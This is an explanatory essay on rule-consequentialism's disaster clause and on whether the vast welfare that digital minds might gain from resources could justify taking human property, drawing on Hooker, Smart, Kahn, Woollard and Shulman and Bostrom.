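# Rule-Consequentialism's Exception for Disasters and Whether Vast Digital Welfare Triggers It

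## Rule-consequentialism, property and digital minds

Rule-consequentialism is the moral theory that an act is wrong if it is forbidden by the ideal code, the set of rules whose general acceptance would have the best expected consequences. Most rule-consequentialists think that this code forbids attacking others, taking what belongs to them (the property rule), breaking promises and lying. They also think that it includes a disaster clause, an overriding rule to prevent disaster even by breaking another rule.

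In ordinary life the two rules rarely conflict. They could conflict on a very large scale if engineers learned to build conscious minds that run on computers and can live well on a small fraction of what a human needs. Energy, land and money that now support humans would then produce far more welfare if these minds had them, and leaving those resources with their human owners would mean forgoing that welfare. Whether that loss would be a disaster of the kind that permits someone to take the owners' property depends on how rule-consequentialists select the ideal code, why they think it protects property, and how much welfare might be at stake.

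### One theft under two theories

Act-consequentialism, a simpler and better-known relative of rule-consequentialism, holds that an act is right only if no available act would have better consequences. Suppose a lodger finds fifty pounds in her landlord's coat and could pass it on, undetected, to a friend who needs it slightly more. The friend would gain eleven units of well-being, the landlord would lose ten, nobody else would be affected, and nothing else the lodger could do would turn out better. According to act-consequentialism, she ought to take the money because doing so would produce one more unit of well-being than leaving it. Rule-consequentialism implies that the theft is wrong, since the ideal code forbids stealing and a difference of one unit is nowhere near a disaster. The philosopher Brad Hooker uses cases of this kind against act-consequentialism in the Stanford Encyclopedia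 of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism*, where he argues that stealing, lying or even murder can be wrong when it would do slightly more good than the alternative.

In practice, act- and rule-consequentialists are closer than this suggests. Hooker (2020) explains in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics* that nearly all act-consequentialists agree that people should make everyday decisions by following rules such as "don't steal". They distinguish how people should decide from what makes an act right, so an act-consequentialist might bring up her children never to steal and still hold that the lodger's theft was right. For a rule-consequentialist, the rules also determine whether an act is right, and there is no further standard by which the theft could be right.

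The theories also differ over whose acceptance of the rules counts. An act-consequentialist looks for the rules that would be best for each person to follow, which might vary between people, while a rule-consequentialist looks for one code for everybody. This matters a good deal for property because an owner's security depends on what other people in general are disposed to do.

### Hooker's formula

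Hooker gave the most influential modern statement of the theory in his book *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000), and Driver (2002) quotes it in full in a review of the book. According to Hooker, an act is wrong if and only if the ideal code of rules forbids it. The ideal code is the one that would have the greatest expected value, measured in well-being "with some priority for the worst off", if the overwhelming majority of everyone everywhere in each new generation internalised it. The costs of getting people to internalise a code count against it. If two or more codes tie for best, the ideal code is the one closest to conventional morality.

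Internalising a rule means coming to be moved by it, not just knowing it. A child who can recite "don't steal" but still takes her brother's money has not internalised the rule. Earlier rule-consequentialists ranked codes by the consequences of people complying with them. Hooker objects that rules have effects apart from the acts they produce. The example in *Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism* is a code with the single rule "maximise the good, impartially considered". Perhaps the only way to get everyone to comply would be to weaken people's love for family and friends until it matched their concern for strangers. Everyone would then obey the rule perfectly but be generally apathetic, and a test based only on compliance would not count that loss.

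Hooker specifies an "overwhelming majority" because no teaching reaches everyone. If every adult had internalised the rule against theft and never broke it, rules about punishing thieves would bring no benefit. Since every rule takes effort to teach, the best code for such a world would leave punishment out. Hooker therefore assumes acceptance by about 90 per cent of people, which preserves the idea of a shared morality while leaving enough people outside it for rules about punishment to be useful. He admits that any exact figure is somewhat arbitrary. Tim Mulgan, Dale Miller and others avoid choosing a figure by asking which code it would be best to teach to everyone, given that the teaching will sometimes fail. Portmore (2009), in *Rule-Consequentialism and Irrelevant Others*, points out that Hooker never says whether "everyone" covers only human beings or all moral agents of any species.

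Hooker specifies "each new generation" because he wants to imagine the code being taught to children who have not yet learned any other morality. If the effort of changing existing attitudes counted, a society's racism would count against a non-racist code, and the ideal code for Mississippi in the 1960s might differ from the ideal code for Michigan. Likewise, the resistance of adults who grew up thinking of their property as untouchable would not count against a code that permitted more taking. The natural selfishness of children does count, since every generation starts with it.

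Expected value is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. In Hooker's illustration, a 40 per cent chance of an outcome worth +5 and a 60 per cent chance of one worth −3 have an expected value of 2 − 1.8 = 0.2. He prefers expected to actual value because he thinks wrongness and blame go together, and nobody deserves blame for following rules whose bad results could not have been foreseen.

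Giving priority to the worst off can change which code is best. Hooker imagines a society with one group of 10,000 people and another of 100,000. Under a first code, each member of the small group has 1 unit of well-being and each member of the large group has 10, for a total of 1,010,000. Under a second code, the levels are 8 and 9, for a total of 980,000. The first code is better if the sums are unweighted, but if the well-being of the worse-off group counts double, the totals become 1,020,000 and 1,060,000, and the second code is better. Hooker regards the choice between weighted and unweighted sums as unresolved. The choice has some bearing on digital minds, because weighting would favour them if they were miserable and count against them if they were already much better off than humans.

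### What a code costs to teach

Internalisation costs explain much of what is distinctive about the theory, and Hooker illustrates them in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy with a short calculation. Code A is simple and fairly undemanding. Once people accept it, its expected value is *n*. Code B is more complicated and asks more of people, and once they accept it, its expected value is *n* + 5. So far B is the better code. But it costs 1 to get a new generation to internalise A and 7 to get one to internalise B:

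| | Value once accepted | Cost of internalisation | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code A | *n* | 1 | *n* − 1 |
| Code B | *n* + 5 | 7 | *n* − 2 |

Code A wins by one unit because B brings 5 more units of benefit but has an internalisation cost 6 units higher. The numbers are invented, but they show that a more refined code's extra benefit has to exceed its extra internalisation cost. B would have been the ideal code if its total internalisation cost had been below 6.

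A moral code is harder to teach the more rules it has, the more complex they are, and the further they go against natural inclination. Complexity mostly makes rules hard to learn and remember, whereas demandingness makes people less motivated to follow them. Children begin by caring chiefly about themselves and a few others. Parents and teachers can widen that concern with effort, but at some point short of complete impartiality, widening it further takes more effort than it is worth. Hooker therefore does not expect the ideal code to require people to give up their own resources whenever somebody else would gain more from them.

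### Why the code forbids taking property

The claim that people need not give away everything they own is different from the claim that nobody may take it from them. The argument for the second claim starts from what would happen if people decided whether to steal by calculating the consequences.

People who tried to pick the act with the highest expected value would often lack the facts. According to Hooker, they would have to know which acts are available, what each might lead to, how good or bad those results would be, and how probable they are. A would-be thief rarely knows all this about the victim's circumstances, let alone about more distant effects. Finding out takes time and effort, which can be more than the decision is worth. Hooker's example is a commuter who spends months researching which of two cheap bicycles to buy and loses forty-five minutes every working day by walking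 in the meantime. The better bicycle could not make up for the lost time.

Bias also tends to make people underestimate the harm their acts do to others when they stand to gain. In *Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism* Hooker notes that most people believe the political party that would benefit them most would also be best for the country. A person who steals only when they calculate that theft would do more good than harm is therefore likely to reach that conclusion too often.

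The last consideration is the effect on everyone else's assurance, meaning their confidence that others will keep rules such as the one against stealing. Nearly everyone knows that self-interest distorts calculation. If owners also knew that their neighbours would take things whenever they had persuaded themselves it was for the best, they would sensibly spend a large share of their time and money on protecting what they had. They would also be slow to enter into long-term arrangements that depended on trust. Even people who never had anything stolen would be worse off. A firm prohibition prevents this harm as well as the thefts themselves. The need for assurance also explains why the ideal code's general requirement to do good for others has to be weaker than its prohibition on theft, since the insecurity would return if doing good were enough to excuse stealing.

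Not all consequentialists accept the point about trust. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003) lists D. H. Hodgson, John Hospers and John Harsanyi among those who argued that trust would break down in a society of act-by-act calculators, and Peter Singer and David Lewis among those who argued that it would not. Hooker thinks that ignorance, the cost of calculation, bias and the need for assurance are each enough to rule out calculation as an everyday way to make decisions, so there would still be a case for some property rule if Singer and Lewis were right. But a very firm rule would be harder to defend, because individuals can correct for ignorance and bias, at least partly, by gathering evidence and taking advice. The damage to assurance comes from other people's fears, which a thief does not reduce by calculating correctly.

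### Digital minds as super-beneficiaries

A digital mind is a mind that runs on computer hardware and matters morally in its own right, whether because it is conscious or for some other reason. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue that such minds could get far more welfare than humans from the same resources. They call a being that does so a super-beneficiary.

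The idea goes back to an objection to utilitarianism, the form of consequentialism that counts only total well-being. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined "utility monsters", who gain enormously more from any sacrifice by others than those others lose. Utilitarianism seems to require everyone else to give up everything for the monster, which Nozick found unacceptable. Derek Parfit replied that it is hard to imagine a life millions of times as worth living as that of the best-off human. He added that large numbers could produce the same result, because there is no conceptual limit to how many good lives there might be. Shulman and Bostrom chose the new term because "utility monster" is pejorative and might offend. They also think such beings might come to exist.

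They describe several routes by which this could happen, the simplest being population growth. Anyone with enough hardware can copy software quickly and exactly, so a population of digital minds could grow as much in a fraction of a human lifetime as a human population does over centuries. Digital minds could also be cheaper to support. A digital mind does not need housing or transport in the human sense or suffer from disease or bad weather, and the hardware to run it will probably become much cheaper than the upkeep of a human body. Digital minds could also think faster. Computer clocks already tick millions of times faster than neurons fire, and a mind that ran a thousand times as fast as a human one would live through a thousand years of experience in a calendar year.

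The most speculative route to super-beneficiaries is intensity of pleasure. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that evolution had reason to make the worst pains stronger, second for second, than the best pleasures. A few moments in a fire can prevent an animal from ever having more offspring, while no single meal affects its reproduction nearly as much. Designers of digital minds would not have to preserve this imbalance. Other routes depend on other theories of welfare. If well-being is getting what one wants, a designer could build minds with wants that are very easy to satisfy. Because there are so many routes, the case for super-beneficiaries does not depend on any one theory of welfare. It does depend on digital minds having welfare at all, and Shulman and Bostrom assume for the sake of argument that suitably designed AI could be conscious. They favour a division of resources that would leave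 humans a share, rather than giving everything to digital minds.

### The estate

In one of their illustrations, the energy needed to sustain one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year. A year's energy for one human would then provide 120 digital life-years. Suppose an estate's land, power supply and income can support 1,000 humans for a year. If used for digital minds instead, the estate would provide 120,000 digital life-years. To keep the example about property rather than killing, suppose also that the owners have enough savings to survive losing the estate, though they would be much poorer.

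Multiplying the 120,000 again by thinking speed would be a mistake, because faster minds need more hardware. Up to a high speed, doubling the speed takes close to twice the hardware. If energy use rises in the same proportion, the estate could run 120,000 minds at ordinary speed or 120 minds at a thousand times that speed, and either would produce 120,000 years of experience. The figure leaves out any extra intensity of pleasure and counts a digital year as worth the same as a human one.

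Nobody has measured what a digital mind would need, and Shulman and Bostrom offer the energy figure as a supposition. Rule-consequentialists can likewise ask what would follow for human property if such minds were possible. On that supposition, two of the arguments for the property rule lose some of their force. Someone who had underestimated a digital mind's energy needs by a factor of ten would still be right that the estate could support more life-years that way, 12,000 rather than 1,000, and the cost of checking would be tiny compared with the amount at stake. The arguments from bias and assurance do not weaken in the same way. A company that built digital minds would have a strong motive to exaggerate how happy they were, and people who knew that a large enough estimate could cost them their property would have good reason to feel insecure.

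The example comes in three versions, each with the same 120,000 life-years at stake. In the rescue case, 120,000 digital minds already exist, but the money to run them has run out. The estate would give each of them a good year instead of deletion or a miserable existence on failing hardware. In the enrichment case, the minds already exist and are secure and happy. The estate would pay to run 120 of them a thousand times faster for a year, adding about a thousand good years of experience to each life. In the creation case, no such minds exist yet, and the estate would create 120,000 happy ones and run them for a year. If the owners keep the estate in this case, no digital mind will have lost anything by their refusal.

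## Why the code makes an exception for disasters

If the property rule had no exceptions, the owners could keep the estate in the rescue, enrichment and creation cases, however much welfare depended on it. Rule-consequentialists allow an exception, but they have to be careful about its scope because they face two opposing objections. The collapse objection is that a theory that admits every useful exception ends up requiring the same acts as act-consequentialism. The rule-worship objection is that it is irrational to keep a rule for the sake of its good effects when breaking it would plainly do more good.

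### From "don't steal" to act-consequentialism

The usual source for the collapse objection is David Lyons's book *Forms and Limits of Utilitarianism* (1965). Hooker sets out the argument in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy using the rule "don't steal". The first case can be the lodger's theft, which would do one unit more good than leaving the money alone. The rule could be amended to "don't steal, except when you can pass the money undetected to someone who needs it slightly more". If everyone complied with the amended rule, they would act as before in every other situation and do one unit more good in the lodger's. Rule-consequentialism therefore seems bound to prefer the amended rule.

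The same step works for other thefts. The next exception might let a hiker take home an old coat that its owner has forgotten, and eventually the rule would contain an exception for every theft that would do more good than leaving the property alone. The same reasoning can add exceptions to the rules about promises and lies. In general, suppose that a code forbids the best available act in some situation. If that act is worth *x* and the act that the code requires is worth *y*, where *x* is greater than *y*, then an otherwise identical code that requires the best act in that situation would be better by *x* − *y*. The ideal code could therefore never forbid the best act, so it would require exactly what act-consequentialism requires, and there would be no reason to adopt rule-consequentialism, which is more complicated.

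A long list of exceptions is one way for this to happen. *規則帰結主義を巡る論争* (Yoshimura 吉村, 2024), a Japanese survey of the debate, describes two others that Hooker considers in his book. The code might consist of the single rule "maximise the expected good", or every rule in it might end with "unless breaking this rule would maximise the good". Perfect compliance with any of these three codes would lead to the same actions.

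### What an exception costs

The argument depends on the assumption that adding an exception changes only what people do in the situation it covers. Hooker rejects this assumption because he ranks codes by the effects of internalising them, not just the effects of complying with them. People who have accepted a rule sometimes misapply it, and everyone else knows this. With each new exception, someone who is tempted to steal has another way to persuade herself that she is allowed to, so other people feel less sure that their property is safe. A long list of exceptions would also take a lot of time and effort to teach.

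An exception can do good each time someone uses it properly and still make a code worse. Suppose that a city has 100,000 landlords, and that each year 1,000 lodgers find themselves in the position described. An exception for them would produce 1,000 units of good. But if it made the landlords uneasy, and each lost a twentieth of a unit through worry or the price of a lock, they would lose 5,000 units in total. The city would be 4,000 units worse off, before counting the effort of teaching the exception and the harm done by lodgers who misjudged their own case.

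The general exception "unless stealing would do more good" is much shorter than a list of exceptions, but it would remove the assurance that the property rule provides. Yoshimura adds that an instruction as abstract as "maximise the good" is hard to turn into a settled disposition. Hooker concludes that the ideal code will have fairly simple rules and that following them will sometimes do less good than breaking them, so the theory does not collapse into act-consequentialism. This is a good reply as long as people are biased, forgetful and wary of each other. It would be weaker for agents who applied complicated rules without error and could prove to others that they did.

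Even a theory that ranked codes by universal compliance would sometimes disagree with act-consequentialism. Yoshimura describes two people who cannot communicate and know nothing about each other. Each can press a button. Pressing both buttons does a great deal of good, pressing only one does a great deal of harm, and pressing neither does nothing. The best rule for both people to comply with is "press the button". But if one of them fails to press, the other would do better not to press, and the rule still requires her to. The two theories disagree here only because rule-consequentialism requires an act that does great harm, so the disagreement does not count in its favor.

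### Smart's charge of rule-worship

The philosopher J. J. C. Smart made the classic complaint about this sort of result in *Extreme and Restricted Utilitarianism* (1956), where "extreme" means what is now called act-utilitarianism and "restricted" means rule-utilitarianism. Suppose that keeping a certain rule has the best possible results in 99 per cent of cases. Smart considered such a rule an excellent rule of thumb for anyone who lacks the time or the impartiality to work out the consequences of an act. But he thought it "monstrous" to say that someone should still obey the rule when she has worked them out, has perfect faith in the impartiality of the calculation, and knows that breaking the rule will have better results this time. He argued that keeping the rule when breaking it would prevent some avoidable misery makes it into "a sort of idol".

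Smart developed the point using a comparison from John Stuart Mill, who had likened moral rules to the nautical almanac, the book of tables that saves sailors from doing astronomy at sea. Smart objected that the almanac always gives the same answer as the full calculation, whereas following a moral rule does not always lead to the best act. He thought a fairer comparison would be with an almanac that was right 99 per cent of the time. Sailors would be sensible to rely on it if they were in a hurry, or if they thought they were likely to make a mistake in the full calculation, just as a biased person might do better to trust a moral rule. But a navigator who had done the calculation and was sure of it would be foolish to follow the almanac instead.

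In Smart's best-known case, a man dying on a desert island makes his friend promise to give his fortune to a jockey club. The friend is later rescued and sees that a hospital could do more good with the money. Nobody else knows about the promise, so breaking it will not weaken anyone's faith in promises. Smart admitted that he would probably keep it himself out of habit, and that anyone who learned the truth would be rational to condemn him for breaking it. He still thought the money ought to go to the hospital.

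The details of the case remove the usual practical reasons for keeping a promise. A rule-consequentialist can answer that if everyone accepted that people may break deathbed promises when nobody will find out, the dying would know this too, and such promises would be worth little to them. This is why the ideal code has a firm rule about promises. Smart could grant this and still ask why the friend, who can see that breaking the promise would do more good on this occasion, has any reason to keep it.

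### The disaster clause

Smart's question is hardest to answer when a great deal is at stake. If breaking a small promise is the only way to save someone's life, nearly everybody, including most non-consequentialists, thinks it should be broken. Rule-consequentialists agree, and the ideal code allows for such cases through its disaster clause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Richard Brandt's essays of 1988 and 1989 for this clause. Brandt had been one of the first to formulate rule-consequentialism clearly, in 1959. Hooker adopted the clause in *Ideal Code, Real World* and has defended it since.

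Card (2007) complained in *Inconsistency and the Theoretical Commitments of Hooker's Rule-Consequentialism* that Hooker had not explained precisely how an exception for disasters was compatible with the rest of his theory. Hooker later explained briefly that the exception is included in the code on the same weighing of costs and benefits as the rules against theft and lying, and that it does well in this weighing because people who follow it prevent disasters.

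The city of landlords shows how this could work. Suppose that ten times a year someone can save a life worth 5,000 units, but only by taking a stranger's car without permission. An exception for such emergencies would bring 50,000 units of good a year. Car owners would have little to fear from it, since emergencies are rare and any of them might need a stranger's car one day. If worry about the exception reduced the welfare of each of 100,000 owners by a hundredth of a unit a year, the total loss would be 1,000 units. The exception would also be easy to teach, because one clause about disasters covers theft, lying and promise-breaking. People would sometimes see a disaster where there was none, and the harm they did would count against the clause, but it would have to reach nearly 49,000 units a year to cancel the benefit.

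Hooker also proposes a limit on the clause, which can require people to make sacrifices that are significant over a whole life, but no greater. This limit applies to what people must give up themselves and leaves open how much they may take from somebody else.

The clause resembles act-consequentialism in overriding other rules to secure better consequences, but it requires much more to be at stake. Hooker imagines an employee whose boss asks whether she left work early the day before. She did, and admitting it will cause some friction, while a lie would almost certainly go undetected. If lying would do slightly more good, act-consequentialism requires her to lie, but rule-consequentialism requires her to tell the truth because a little friction with her boss is not a disaster. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hooker writes that the clause applies only when there is "a very much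 larger difference" in expected value.

He allows rare exceptions to this. If one outcome barely counts as a disaster and the alternative barely falls short, the slight difference between them is enough to trigger the clause. So it matters a good deal how bad an outcome must be to count as a disaster.

The disaster clause answers only part of Smart's objection. He objected to keeping a rule whenever breaking it would do more good, and the clause permits breaking one only when that would do a great deal more good. A rule-consequentialist can therefore agree that the hospital should have the dead man's fortune if it would use the money to save lives, but must still keep the promise to give it to the jockey club if the hospital would use it only somewhat better.

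### The charge of incoherence

The remaining part of Smart's complaint is close to another objection, that rule-consequentialism is incoherent. Robert Card gives the example of a judge who could avert a riot by convicting an innocent person. The ideal code presumably forbids this unless the riot would be a disaster. Yet the code was chosen for the good it does, and here it prevents the judge from doing more good. For about thirty years from the mid-1960s, critics commonly presented this objection as half of a dilemma in which rule-consequentialism either collapses into act-consequentialism or has rules that frustrate its own aim.

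Hooker answers that the theory has no such aim. It claims that rules should be selected by their consequences and that the selected rules determine which acts are wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, it does not also claim that people must always maximise the good. Rule-consequentialists need not have that goal themselves either. Their basic motive could be to act in ways they can defend impartially. They could believe that they do this by following impartially justified rules, and that rule-consequentialism gives the best account of such rules. Someone who thought like this could refuse to convict the innocent person without contradicting herself.

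This defence restricts how anyone can argue for the theory. Someone who adopts rule-consequentialism because they think good consequences are what ultimately matter seems to have the aim that Hooker denies having. Hooker relies instead on reflective equilibrium, the method of adjusting general principles and particular moral judgements to each other until they fit. He thinks rule-consequentialism fits our judgements about theft, promises and so on at least as well as its rivals, and also bases those judgements on a single impartial principle.

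Card thinks this only replaces one problem with another. In his view, the theory is either inconsistent or "desperately unmotivated" as a form of consequentialism, because fitting people's moral convictions adds no value that consequentialists recognise. Hooker regards the lack of a consequentialist starting point as an advantage, since an argument that began from one would beg the question against non-consequentialists. That seems a fair reply to the charge of inconsistency, but it will not persuade readers who came to the theory because they cared about consequences.

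A more difficult version of the objection is about reasons. Rajczi, in *On the Incoherence Objection to Rule-Consequentialism*, accepts that Hooker has defeated the older version. But rule-consequentialism ranks rules by how much good they would do, which suggests that more of that good is better. It is natural to think that people have moral reason to bring about such a good, and stronger reason the more of it they can bring about. If so, whenever the rules require something other than the best act, people have most moral reason to do the best act. The theory would then require them to do something they have most moral reason not to do.

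Rajczi considers three replies. A rule-consequentialist might say that persons, not welfare, are what fundamentally matters. But if the value of persons gives us reason to promote their welfare, the problem returns, and if it gives us reason only to respect them, it is hard to see why respect should require following the rules that would maximise welfare. She might instead say, as Derek Parfit suggested, that the best rules are the ones everyone could rationally will to be universal laws. This is coherent, but it makes the theory's foundation Kantian. Finally, she might say it is a basic fact that we have decisive moral reason to follow the ideal code. Rajczi finds this position consistent, but it leaves the rule-consequentialist with no answer to someone who asks why. Smart had made fun of the same gap when he wrote that one might as well pick a man to play for Australia because all his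 brothers had been picked. Rajczi concludes that the objection is a serious problem for the theory but not a refutation, and that it has to be weighed against the problems of rival theories.

Two recent defences try to supply the missing explanation by starting from the purpose of morality. Susan Wolf treats morality as a practice made up of rules, offices and penalties. Even if the point of the practice is the greatest good of the greatest number, she argues, that need not be the point of each participant's life or of each of her actions. David Copp takes the purpose of morality to be letting the members of a society live together with little conflict, meet their needs and cooperate. In *The Rule Worship and Idealization Objections Revisited and Resisted* (2020), he argues that rule-consequentialism is a "second-order" theory about the nature and point of morality. On this view, it does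 not compete directly with act-consequentialism, and could even help to decide between that and other theories of how to act.

If Wolf and Copp are right, Smart's sailor has a reason to keep the rule, because it belongs to a practice worth having that would not survive if everyone dropped its rules whenever their own calculations went the other way. Hooker accepts this picture of morality but points out that it needs its own argument, which he again expects to come from reflective equilibrium. Someone who sees morality as a means of doing as much good as possible on each occasion has no reason yet to accept it. On Copp's version, it also matters who belongs to the society. Digital minds that already lived and worked among humans might well belong, but the minds in the creation case cannot, because they do not exist.

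According to Yoshimura, few philosophers now think the dilemma of collapse or incoherence is fatal. But he warns that many objections to rule-consequentialism arise because it uses rules, and that its defenders tend to answer them with changes that bring it closer to act-consequentialism. It is therefore always worth checking whether the revised theory is still an alternative to act-consequentialism.

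### A wider or a narrower clause

The disaster clause is a repair of this kind. How far it moves rule-consequentialism toward act-consequentialism depends on the stakes ceiling, the size of gain above which the ideal code would allow someone to take protected property. If the ceiling were 1,000 units, the two theories would disagree about a theft that did 1 or 999 units more good than leaving the property alone, but agree about one that did 1,001 units more. With a ceiling of 10 they would disagree only about small gains, and with a ceiling of zero they would never disagree about theft. Widening the clause by lowering the ceiling therefore leads back to the collapse of rule-consequentialism into act-consequentialism.

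A threshold of a million units would keep the theories clearly distinct, but it would also forbid a theft that did 999,999 units more good than leaving the property alone, and Smart would ask what justifies that. A clause that covers only certain kinds of loss, such as harms to people who already exist, would have much the same effect. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hooker claims that rule-consequentialism, with its disaster clause, cannot fairly be accused of potentially leading to disaster. A narrow enough definition of "disaster" would make that true of almost any theory, but it wouldn't make anyone better off.

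In principle, the ceiling belongs where the good people would do by using the clause properly most exceeds the harm from mistakes and lost assurance and the effort of teaching it. In ordinary life there has been little need to work out where that is, because people would do nearly the same things if the ceiling were somewhat higher or lower. Few disasters can be prevented only by theft, and most of those are obvious cases, such as an emergency that requires taking a stranger's car.

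Super-beneficiaries would make the choice matter much more. The estate could provide 120,000 digital life-years a year. If losing them counts as a disaster in all three cases, the clause permits someone to take the estate. The same reasoning then applies to the next estate, and to any farm, power station or savings account that could support digital minds. On property, the code would require almost exactly what act-consequentialism requires. People would also lose the assurance that kept the lodger's exception out of the code, and it is unclear whether a rule still exists if its exception always applies.

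If the loss does not count as a disaster, the property rule holds, and the owners keep an estate that could have supported 120,000 good lives. The money that Smart wanted to send to the hospital is trivial by comparison. The worry about reasons also grows, because on the view that Rajczi describes, the moral reason to do the best act becomes stronger in proportion to the good it would do. A basic reason to respect property, which has to outweigh only a single unit of good in the lodger's case, would have to outweigh 120,000 years of good life for every year that the owners kept the estate.

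## How large a disaster must be before property may be taken

How large a disaster must be to justify breaking a rule depends on the rule. Woodard (2022), in *Reasons for Rule Consequentialists*, quotes a rough scale from Hooker's book, on which someone may break a small promise to prevent a small disaster, but may steal only to prevent a larger one, and may seriously injure innocent people only to prevent one much larger still. Hooker does not put a figure on any of these thresholds, and he concedes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that rule-consequentialists may need to be clearer about them.

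Woollard (2022) points out in *Hooker's rule-consequentialism, disasters, demandingness, and arbitrary distinctions* that using the same standard of disaster for every rule would have absurd results. If one death never counted as a disaster, nobody could break a promise to save a life, but if it always counted, anyone could cut off one person's legs to save another person's life. Woollard therefore defines a disaster relative to a rule and a context. For example, an outcome is a disaster relative to the rule against stealing if the ideal code would permit stealing in that context to avoid it.

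The ceilings differ because some exceptions do more harm than others. In the city described earlier, an exception for taking cars in emergencies saved ten lives a year, worth 50,000 units, while the owners lost about 1,000 units to worry. Suppose another exception let people cut off a stranger's leg to save a life. If ten victims a year lost 2,000 units each, they would lose 20,000 in total. If the city's 100,000 residents also lost half a unit each through fear of being next, that would add 50,000. The exception would do 70,000 units of harm and 50,000 of good, so the ideal code would leave it out. On these invented figures, it would be worth having only if each amputation saved at least two lives.

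### Comfortable and destitute owners

Taking an estate is a kind of theft, but thefts range from borrowing a car for an afternoon to leaving a family with nothing. Owners who lose an estate and remain comfortable still lose wealth, plans and perhaps a home they were fond of. That is much worse than losing a car for an afternoon, so taking an estate should require a larger disaster, though one well below the size required for serious injury.

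Owners left destitute may go hungry or be unable to pay for medical treatment. Taking their property then harms them much as injuring them would, so the ceiling should be close to the one for injury. The ideal code may also give extra weight to the welfare of the worst off, who would now include these owners. People who could lose everything also have more to fear than people who could lose only what they can spare, so they would spend more on protecting their property.

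On the figures used for the estate, the energy that keeps one human alive could support 120 digital minds for the same period. If 120 minds faced deletion, taking a year's energy from a millionaire to save them would be an easy case for the disaster clause. Taking it from a pensioner who would die without it would amount to killing one person to save 120, which many people would hesitate to allow. The estate's owners are more like the millionaire, because they would be much poorer but survive.

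### Taking from a few

Hooker's scale puts bodily harm well above theft. Lawlor (2004), in *Hooker's Ideal Code and the Sacrifice Problem*, doubts that rule-consequentialism reliably protects even people's bodies. He borrows an example from G. A. Cohen in which eye transplants are easy and safe and the state holds a lottery whose losers each give an eye to someone who would otherwise be blind. Hooker's priority for the worst off does not help the losers, because blind people are worse off than people with one eye. That priority would also favour taking hearts and livers from people who had lived long and fulfilling lives to save others who would die young.

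In correspondence with Lawlor, Hooker tentatively suggested that he might accept the eye lottery, and that redistributing eyes differs only in degree from redistributing wealth. To decide, he proposed comparing a code that gave people rights over their body parts with one that included the lottery. The comparison would have to count healthy people's unease and the burden of internalising the lottery rule. Lawlor grants that these considerations might favour the rights, but thinks the result is unclear.

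Lawlor also describes a way to reduce the unease. Society could pick out a small group as donors, or even breed people for the purpose, so that everyone else would know their organs were safe. The donors would be far more unhappy than anyone had been under the lottery, but total unhappiness might fall. If society took nothing from them until a certain age, they might still be better off than the blind and the terminally ill, so priority for the worst off might not protect them either. Lawlor admits that his argument is far from conclusive. He adds that it seems wrong to need a cost-benefit analysis to know whether breeding donors is permissible, and Hooker concedes that many people will feel this way.

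The same device could be used against property. Suppose the disaster clause allowed people to take only the hundred largest estates. In the city of landlords, worry among 100,000 people caused a total loss of 5,000 units. If only 100 owners had anything to fear, each could lose ten units and the total would be only 1,000. The argument from assurance is powerful because nearly everyone owns something and wants to keep it. It is a much weaker defense of a small class of very rich owners, unless other people suspect that the class will grow. They would have reason to suspect this if estates were taken to support digital minds, since the next hundred estates could support digital minds just as well.

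### Eight million Londoners

Wherever the threshold for taking property lies, some losses will fall just below it. Arneson (2005) asked why the ideal code should treat these near-disasters differently from disasters. If keeping a rule is irrational and wrong when it leads to disaster, why is it not also irrational and wrong when it leads to something almost as bad?

Kahn (2013), in *Rule consequentialism and disasters*, imagines that a demon will torture 8,000,000 Londoners for a year unless John tells Harriet a lie. John should obviously lie, and the disaster clause lets him. He should also lie if the demon would torture only 7,999,999 people, or 7,999,998. Kahn supposes that if the number keeps falling by one, the torture will eventually affect too few people to count as a disaster. Rule-consequentialists then have to explain why John may lie to save a certain number of people but not to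 save one fewer.

Hooker responds to such worries by saying that "disaster" is a vague word and that morality is vague in the same places. Kahn thinks this defence would be adequate, because every plausible moral theory needs something like a disaster clause and would share the difficulty. But he denies that the word is vague in the sense that matters to rule-consequentialism. In his view, a situation is a disaster if and only if allowing everyone to break a rule when that is the only way to prevent it would have greater net value than not allowing this.

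Suppose that taking an estate to save digital minds from deletion does one unit of good for each mind saved. Suppose also that allowing such takings does 40,000 units of harm per estate, counting the owners' losses, the damage to assurance and the effects of mistakes. On Kahn's definition, the loss of 40,001 minds is a disaster and the loss of 40,000 is not, because allowing people to take the estate to save 40,000 would bring no net benefit. Kahn can therefore answer Arneson that near-disasters are different because the world would be no better if everyone could break the rule to prevent them. He adds that the line is not arbitrary, since rule-consequentialism provides a moral reason for drawing it there.

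### Why the line may be vague

Woollard agrees with Kahn that a disaster is whatever the ideal code would let people break a rule to prevent. She objects first that his example assumes a single standard for all rules. Hooker has written that one death is enough of a disaster to justify a soldier deserting his post, and a year of torture may be as bad as death. John should therefore lie to save even one Londoner, so no case in the series is a near-disaster. The puzzle would return only if the demon demanded something worse than a lie, such as cutting off Harriet's finger.

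Her main objection is that Kahn leaves out internalisation. He defines the ideal code as the rules that would have the best consequences if everyone accepted them, without counting the cost of getting people to accept them. Deciding what counts as a disaster then looks like comparing two definite sums. (In a footnote, Woollard credits the philosopher Luke Elson with the point that even these sums may be indefinite, if there is no definite answer about which animals count morally or how to weigh different parts of well-being. The same could be true of digital minds.)

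Once internalisation counts, an exact threshold seems a bad thing to teach. People would have to learn a different number for each combination of rule, sacrifice and context. They would also have to feel a huge moral difference between, say, 499 victims and 500. An extra victim matters just as much between 498 and 499, yet the rule would treat those two cases alike. Woollard compares this to a code that treated pain as more or less important depending on whether it happened on a Tuesday. Telling people that the ideal code drew the line there would not help them accept it, because they would want to know why.

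Woollard is slightly unsure whether a rule-consequentialist can use this argument. Moral judgements are supposed to follow from the ideal code, but the argument seems to rely on a judgement about which distinctions are arbitrary in order to choose that code. She suggests treating the argument instead as a demand that the code be coherent. The argument also seems to avoid the problem if children who had not yet learned any morality would find such a rule hard to accept, since this would then count like any other difficulty in teaching a code.

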